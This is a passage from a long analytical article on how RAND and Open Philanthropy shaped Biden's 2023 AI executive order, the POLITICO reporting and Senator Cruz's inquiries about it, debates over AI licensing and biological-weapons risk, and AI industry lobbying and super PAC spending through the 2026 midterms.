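In section 4, Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. He ordered a framework to encourage companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences and suspicious buyers. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. The rest of the section covered critical infrastructure, the labelling of AI-generated content, models with public weights, federal data and a memorandum on national security.

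### Did the order adopt all six recommendations?

Alstott (2023) gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* on 19 September, almost six weeks before Biden signed the order. Cruz later claimed that the order "captures all six", but the text of section 4 does not support this.

| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 did | Match |
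|---|---|---|
| Make owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations | Required reports of clusters; sought identity checks only for foreign cloud customers; set no security standard for clusters | Partial |
| Make developers protect models trained with more than 10^26 operations from theft and leaks | Made developers above the same threshold report their protections, without requiring any | Partial |
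| Require independent assessments before and during training and before release, with unsafe models held back | Made developers report the results of red-team tests | Slight |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | No equivalent | None |
| Make gene synthesis companies and device makers verify their customers | Encouraged customer screening, backed by conditions on federal research money | Partial |
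| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Encouraged sequence screening in the same way, with no set length | Partial |

Section 4 covered the subjects of five recommendations, but mostly turned Alstott's requirements into reporting duties or incentives. The biggest gap is in the third row, on independent assessment. Alstott compared this assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and wanted the government to be able to stop a model's development or release. Biden did not adopt that part, which is the closest to Alstott's April proposal.

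The gap does not prove that RAND had little influence. A president cannot easily create a licensing system without Congress, so White House lawyers may have removed what officials wanted to keep. The shared threshold of 10^26 operations also supports Cruz's claim. Alstott applied it to the same kind of model for the same purpose, although two groups might choose such a round number independently. The cluster thresholds differ more. Alstott suggested 10,000 advanced chips, which would reach about a tenth of the order's threshold if they were Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023. Each H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training.

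The testimony may not have come first. If RAND staff were already sending drafts to the White House by September, Alstott could have been recommending measures he knew were under private discussion.

### Technical help or a funder's priorities

RAND's defenders regard all this as normal. Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND centre on biological threats and emerging technologies, complained to VentureBeat that Bordelon's article had a "conspiratorial tone". He said RAND had advised policymakers for decades and "it is literally what we do". He added that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order. Nevo had co-written a report on protecting model weights that RAND had just published, but he pointed out that AI companies had promised the White House to secure their weights months before the report came out. This is a good argument against tracing the provision to that report,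 but it does not rule out earlier RAND advice, because Alstott was circulating his licensing proposal before the companies made their promises in July.

RAND gave a narrower account in September 2025. A spokesperson told Fox News, for its article *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers had provided expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it. This is compatible with Bordelon's report if Matheny, on the recording, was describing his staff's work rather than his own. But the claim that RAND acted on request is hard to reconcile with its earlier description of "initial recommendations", unless officials had asked an open question and RAND supplied the answer.

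Critics can point to section 4, which required developers to report tests of whether a model could replicate itself or help someone make a biological weapon. These are among the dangers that most concern Open Philanthropy. Matheny had also described the strategy himself in a 2017 speech to an effective altruism conference, quoted by Fox News. He said there was "low-hanging fruit" in government for effective altruists to pick and that even "fairly junior positions" could carry great influence. He recommended think tanks and contractors as a way to exert influence from outside.

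However, the defence and intelligence agencies worried about biological weapons long before Open Philanthropy existed. The order also had whole sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, the present-day problems that critics feared the foundation would push aside. Section 4 shows that the foundation's concerns were considered, but not that they displaced the others.

Dated drafts and emails could settle much of the argument. If White House officials had already decided to make developers report large training runs and asked RAND where to set the threshold, RAND gave technical help. If RAND sent them the idea and the wording and they adopted both, the researcher's word "influence" is fair. It would also help to know whether officials asked for drafts from experts who thought catastrophic risks were exaggerated. Determining whether Open Philanthropy influenced RAND would require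 comparing RAND staff's advice before and after April 2023. For now, there is good evidence that RAND influenced section 4 but little that Open Philanthropy's money changed RAND's advice.

The public cannot request Biden's White House papers under the Freedom of Information Act until January 2030, and the Act does not cover RAND, a private organisation. The Commerce Department's correspondence is easier to obtain.

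### The planned NIST grant

Congress was asking about RAND's research before Bordelon's article appeared. On 14 December 2023, two days before the article, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency setting up the US AI Safety Institute. They included the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. According to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023), the members wanted NIST to award research money openly and complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential".

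POLITICO's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, published later that month, explained the reason for the letter. A spokesperson for Lucas said NIST had told committee staff on 2 November that it planned to fund two outside groups without any apparent competition. The agency then failed to mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or at a staff briefing on 11 December. The RAND article therefore cannot have prompted the letter, although the members could have read Bordelon's October report.

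The lawmakers did not name the groups. POLITICO identified RAND as one of them, citing two anonymous people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a major technology company. The specialist's employer may have had its own interest in who advised NIST. Lucas's spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was one of the groups. But the letter's footnotes gave some support, because they cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. RAND has its own process for reviewing publications, which differs from academic peer review.

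NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made "no determinations". RAND did not answer POLITICO's questions about a partnership. It is unclear what became of the grant. The lawmakers' complaint about methods and open competition was narrower than the criticism of effective altruism in POLITICO's report, and easier for NIST to act on.

### Cruz's letters

Cruz used the series more directly. In July 2024, as the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Commerce and Transportation departments. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported on the letters on 9 July. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* said the letters opened an inquiry into whether technology companies were paying officials who carried out the executive order.

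The White House had said in April that agencies had completed all the tasks due within 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. In the letter to the Commerce Department, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz suggested that the agencies had made up the difference with staff on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. He cited Bordelon's October report for the concern that such fellows serve their funders, and he also cited Thompson's two articles on Eric Schmidt.

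The suggestion was speculative, and Cruz partly acknowledged this by listing other ways agencies could have met the deadlines, such as giving existing employees extra work. He had a stronger basis for complaining that agencies don't have to report these loans to the government's personnel office, which makes it hard for Congress to count them. But he asserted that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside, although part of his evidence concerned fellows supported by Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. He also assumed that borrowed staff cost the government nothing, although the Act allows an agency to reimburse the lender.

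Cruz's letter to RAND of 13 September drew on the December article and on Bordelon's February 2024 report on lobbying. He asked RAND to explain its role in the order, name everyone who had worked on it, and identify staff whose pay came from another organisation. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) adds that he wanted a list of meetings. He gave RAND two weeks to reply, but RAND had no legal duty to do so because a senator in the minority cannot issue a subpoena alone.

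Anyone trying to establish RAND's role would ask these questions, but the rest of Cruz's letter is less careful. Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it is not. He described Matheny as a current trustee at Anthropic, though VentureBeat had reported that his term would end in December 2023. He also presented the order as a plan to control what Americans "can see and share", but Section 4's content provisions deal mainly with detecting and labelling AI-generated material, blocking abusive sexual imagery and authenticating the government's own publications. Cruz used Bordelon's reporting, which concerned a funder's fear of catastrophe, in an argument about censorship.

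### Ben Buchanan's salary

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, published on 17 April 2026, drew on personnel documents that the paper had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents bear on Cruz's assumption about who pays. While Matheny worked in the White House, from March 2021 to June 2022, he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to hire Ben Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown think tank funded by Open Philanthropy. Matheny had been the center's founding director.

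Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. His pay therefore came from taxpayers, not from a donor as in a sponsor-funded fellowship. The remaining concern is about networks. A foundation had built up a research centre, and the centre's former director recruited Buchanan, a colleague there, into the White House, where he helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. The paper conceded that these ties do not mean donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

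Buchanan told the paper that he had "scrupulously complied" with legal and ethics rules and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Buchanan later became the White House's special adviser on AI, so his connection with Matheny is relevant to how RAND's views came to be considered there. But the loan began well before the order and before Matheny went to RAND, and it is not evidence of who wrote section 4.

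### Revocation

Cruz became chairman of the Commerce Committee in January 2025, which gave him more power to press his questions, but Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. That removed the legal basis for the duty to report large models and clusters, less than fifteen months after Biden had created it. Some of the order's tasks have since returned in a different form. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds similarities in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, and describes the newer order as expanding voluntary oversight of advanced models without introducing licensing.

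## Motives, licensing, evidence and fairness

### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy had close ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, though Cruz was wrong to call it their charitable arm. Bordelon described these ties in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. In 2016 OpenAI's Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. The next year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.

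The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI policy, held one of Anthropic's four board seats. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had been a roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. RAND's Jason Matheny had just become a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, though RAND described him as "financially disinterested".

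David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought Congress should know who was paying the people advising it. As a comparison, he imagined AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that looked independent. The comparison works even if everyone involved is sincere, because a senator would still want to know where the money came from.

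Moskovitz replied that any return on his Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy, and that he had invested for the same reason he gave grants, to make AI safer. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an equity investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He said it was "misguided" to think the foundation, its funders or its grantees were motivated by money.

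The clearest financial interests were therefore Moskovitz's stake and, presumably, whatever Daniela Amodei owned as a co-founder. In 2023 Moskovitz had only promised to transfer his stake to charity, but he did so in 2025. The transfer answers the charge that he stood to get richer, but it doesn't remove every interest, because a charity that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when the company does well. By 2026 Anthropic was worth more than $960 billion.

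Good evidence also suggests that the belief came before the financial interest. Open Philanthropy funded AI safety research years before Anthropic existed. In June 2023, while RAND's researchers were promoting licensing, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". A network working for Anthropic's profits would hardly have promoted licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman did favour it, but Bordelon did not report that Moskovitz had a stake in OpenAI.

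But conflict-of-interest rules exist partly because even sincere people misjudge questions in which they, their friends or their families have a stake. Someone who believes that advanced AI is dangerous, and that Anthropic is the company most likely to handle it well, can end up supporting rules that help Anthropic without ever thinking about money. Disclosure is a reasonable remedy, and it would have been a small burden for Open Philanthropy.

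### Who gains from licensing

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence before working on advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that only some companies would be able to comply, so licensing would entrench the existing leaders, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine replied that the rules would put special costs on those companies, giving an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers whose less dangerous systems would be exempt.

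Levine and Raji were talking about different competitors. Levine meant start-ups that build something small and never need a licence. Raji was worried about a company that wants to build a model as powerful as OpenAI's and has to pay for lawyers, safety tests and security before it has much revenue. An established company can spread the same costs over far more customers. Both could be right about the same law, which might exempt small developers while protecting the leading companies from their next serious rival. The amount of protection would depend on the licensing threshold, the cost of an application and how long officials took to decide.

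Some supporters of licensing would not have minded if it concentrated the industry. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, told Bordelon in December 2023 that many in the movement think a few closely watched developers are safer than a large number of them. On that view, some concentration is one of the aims of licensing. That position is coherent, but Levine's defence did not mention it.

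Congress never passed a licensing law, so the nearest test of one came from the executive branch. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, although Trump's executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

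The episode favours Levine on one point, because the burden fell on the two companies that Raji had named as likely winners, and Anthropic went almost three weeks without its best products. But Raji's prediction was about companies that never get started, and two interventions against established developers are little evidence about such companies. Anthropic could also afford to fight for its position in Washington, where it had hired six more outside lobbying firms since late 2025, and a newcomer could not easily do the same.

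Neither of them had discussed the risk that now looks most serious. The government acted against Anthropic, which was already in a bitter dispute with the administration, without a licensing statute that set criteria and deadlines. Such a statute might have given the company more protection.

### The evidence on catastrophic risk

Bordelon's longest article on the movement's ideas was "When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington", published on 30 December 2023 and reposted elsewhere as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. Its critics claimed that existential risk had little evidence behind it and, separately, that attention to it left less for bias, privacy, copyright and other harms that AI was already causing.

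An anonymous researcher in AI and biosecurity complained that Washington had "skipped entirely over" research into whether AI raised the risk of biological weapons. A study by researchers with Open Philanthropy funding had suggested that chatbots could make such weapons easier to develop. Raji attacked it, saying anyone could find the same material with Google. Two more biosecurity researchers, also anonymous, said they had seen little or no evidence that current or future models would raise the risk significantly.

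Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered that data on catastrophes is always limited because they haven't happened yet. He recalled that people had derided the foundation's pandemic work as speculative, and that when COVID-19 arrived, the foundation wished it had done more. Berger also acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement". His argument is a good reason not to wait for proof, but it applies equally to any imagined disaster, so we can't use it to judge how much attention this one deserves.

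The claims about biological weapons are the part of the argument that researchers can test, and studies since then have partly vindicated each side. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) compared AI models with expert virologists on practical laboratory questions that were hard to answer with a web search. The best model beat 94 percent of the experts on questions in their own specialities, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a chatbot offers only what Google does.

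But answering questions is easier than doing the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which about 150 people with little laboratory experience attempted biology tasks. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet, which is the comparison Raji's objection calls for. The AI group was no more likely to complete the core set of tasks, though it did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

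Raji's scepticism about the models of 2023 therefore holds up well, but the anonymous researchers' doubts about future models are less well supported, because the trial used mid-2025 systems and models have improved a great deal since. Neither study measured the risk of extinction, and a person who can do more laboratory work is still a long way from causing a pandemic.

The distraction argument depends on how much attention Congress can spare. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that legislators would act on AI once and then move on. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told Bordelon that he believed people warning of existential threats were sincere, but that very few of them asked him to regulate facial recognition. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for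 American Innovation and an ally of the movement, said Congress could and should address both, but weakened his case by calling facial recognition bias a "major distraction".

Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, gave the most direct evidence of displacement. She said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to present their work as being about catastrophes, explicitly to win more Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated the foundation's first grant in 2016, and that the foundation had not paid it to work on existential risks. Both accounts could be accurate, because Connell was describing what managers said and the centre its programme.

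Fear of extinction has not stopped voters, at least, from acting on more immediate concerns. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on midterm election day in November 2026. Chow (2026) also found, in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, that opposition to data centres helped decide important races.

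### Complaints about the coverage

Effective altruists discussed the series at length online, and many thought it unfair. They objected that Bordelon quoted mocking remarks about "Terminator" scenarios as though nobody in the movement had asked how likely a catastrophe was. They also thought he held criticism to a lower standard than defence. In the October report, for instance, he followed Levine's argument about licensing by saying that many experts disagreed, but gave little of their reasoning. One reader complained that he treated industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as sinister.

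Others in the movement disagreed. One thought it was perfectly reasonable to raise the investments, board seats and marriage, but suspected that foundations close to other industries would look no better. Another, who had compiled a list of POLITICO's articles for fellow effective altruists, thought Bordelon was no harder on the movement than on the other lobbies he covered.

The complaints about tone apply most strongly to the December article. Connell called the movement a "cult", and Bordelon used the same word in his opening paragraphs, attributing it to "some observers". He also reported on group houses, polyamory and a supposed habit of going by three initials. None of this helps a reader judge whether a donor influenced a bill. But he quoted defenders at some length, including Hammond's view that the movement deserved credit for taking AI seriously so early.

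His anonymous sources are harder to dismiss. They said they feared losing money from funders linked to the movement, which is plausible in a field where Open Philanthropy funded so much. But a reader can't tell whether they had lost an argument or a grant to the people they were criticising. One of them supplied the phrase "epic infiltration", which is an insult rather than a checkable fact. The case is better without them, since Raji, Venkatasubramanian, Connell and Hanson all made versions of it under their own names.

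The desk did cover industry money, contrary to the charge that it ignored the subject. In November 2023 Hailey Fuchs and Bordelon published "AI Policy Yields a Goldmine for Lobbyists", and a month later Bordelon reported on the technology companies funding congressional fellows. POLITICO has also used colourful language about the industry's political operatives, as well as about effective altruists. In July 2026 it profiled Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, the largest political network funded by the AI industry. The profile's opening, reposted under the title *Big Money Moves to Block AI Regulations*, puts them "at the helm of the Death Star".

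### How other outlets retold the series

Some retellings went further than Bordelon had. Four days after the October report, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Fortune*, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Horizon's website listed many of the fellows and where they worked. The blog Naked Capitalism alleged both infiltration and favouritism towards Silicon Valley in the headline of *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), presenting the motive critics suspected as the network's purpose.

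Writers with very different politics took up the idea of a hidden network. On the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* blamed the movement's think tanks for Biden's restrictions on chip exports. On the right, Cruz used the idea in his letters, and the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* applied it to journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose largest donor is Open Philanthropy, pays fellows to work at outlets such as Bloomberg, *TIME* and NBC News. The Examiner found that the fellows often wrote about AI safety and regulation.

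Reporters hired to cover AI would write about those subjects anyway, so the finding needs a comparison with other AI reporters at the same outlets. Cillian Crosson, the centre's director, said newsrooms kept complete editorial control. The paper itself noted that NBC had disclosed a conflict when its fellow covered a dispute involving another Tarbell donor. NBC disclosed more than a Senate office has to disclose about a fellow's original funder.

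### Whether the network took over Washington

The headline of the October report said that the network "took over" Washington, but the text described more than a dozen fellows, several well-funded think tanks and a few sympathetic senators. By comparison, Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 2,136 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023. Clients hired AI lobbyists 3,410 times that year, more than double the previous year's total. Public Citizen attributed only about a fifth of those hirings to the technology industry, and much of the rest to banks, health companies and others. A fellow in a senator's office can have more influence than an outside lobbyist, but the difference isn't large enough to make this a takeover.

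Bordelon's own later reporting supports this. In May 2024, seven months after the first report, he published "In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand", which described a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was a business opportunity and that strict rules would help China. Lieu, who had once said AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House AI task force, called licensing "the wrong path".

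The change was smaller than the two headlines imply, because Lieu had already been noncommittal in the December article. The lobbyists also weren't solely responsible for what followed. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported in 2024 that lawmakers and lobbyists judged the industry's campaign a success because no AI regulation had moved, but Congress fails to pass most bills, whether or not anyone campaigns against them. The safety advocates' main success was the 2023 executive order, which RAND contributed to and Trump later revoked.

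By 2026 the sums were larger than any in the series. Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers and a few executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

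The two main networks disagree about regulation. The table draws on Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026), Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation under a single national standard | Stronger safeguards |
| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
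| Money after the first quarter of 2026 | Over $140 million raised to date | Over $50 million in hand at its non-profit |
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who lost | About $15 million for Bores |
| Florida's 25th District, general election | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz, who won | $857,426 for Scott Singer, who lost |

Sledge reported that Anthropic barred Public First's non-profit from using its gifts to pay for election spending. Even so, a leading AI company now openly funds the campaign for stricter rules, which makes the commercial interest easier to see. In 2023, Bordelon had to infer such support from links with a foundation. OpenAI's president is funding the other side, which shows that AI companies do not all share the same interest.

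Safety groups outspent their opponents at first, by nearly $28 million to $22 million as of late June, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). They owed that lead to the Manhattan primary, where Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher; in all other races combined, they had spent less than their opponents. Lasher promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores and told both companies that he would not take his cues from them. Public First also backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who in October 2023 had dismissed existential risks as science fiction. Its Democratic arm spent about $1.6 million on her, so it was evidently not choosing candidates by whether they feared extinction.

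Neither network could claim much success in the November elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, Sataua reported. The largest sum in a competitive general election race was the $4.8 million that Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that supports data centres spent on Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the crypto and AI industries' money in competitive races had gone to losing candidates. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

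A group that loses elections can still have influence, however. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians about what will happen if they lead a push for regulation. If a legislator drops a bill for that reason, the election results won't show it. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the vote.
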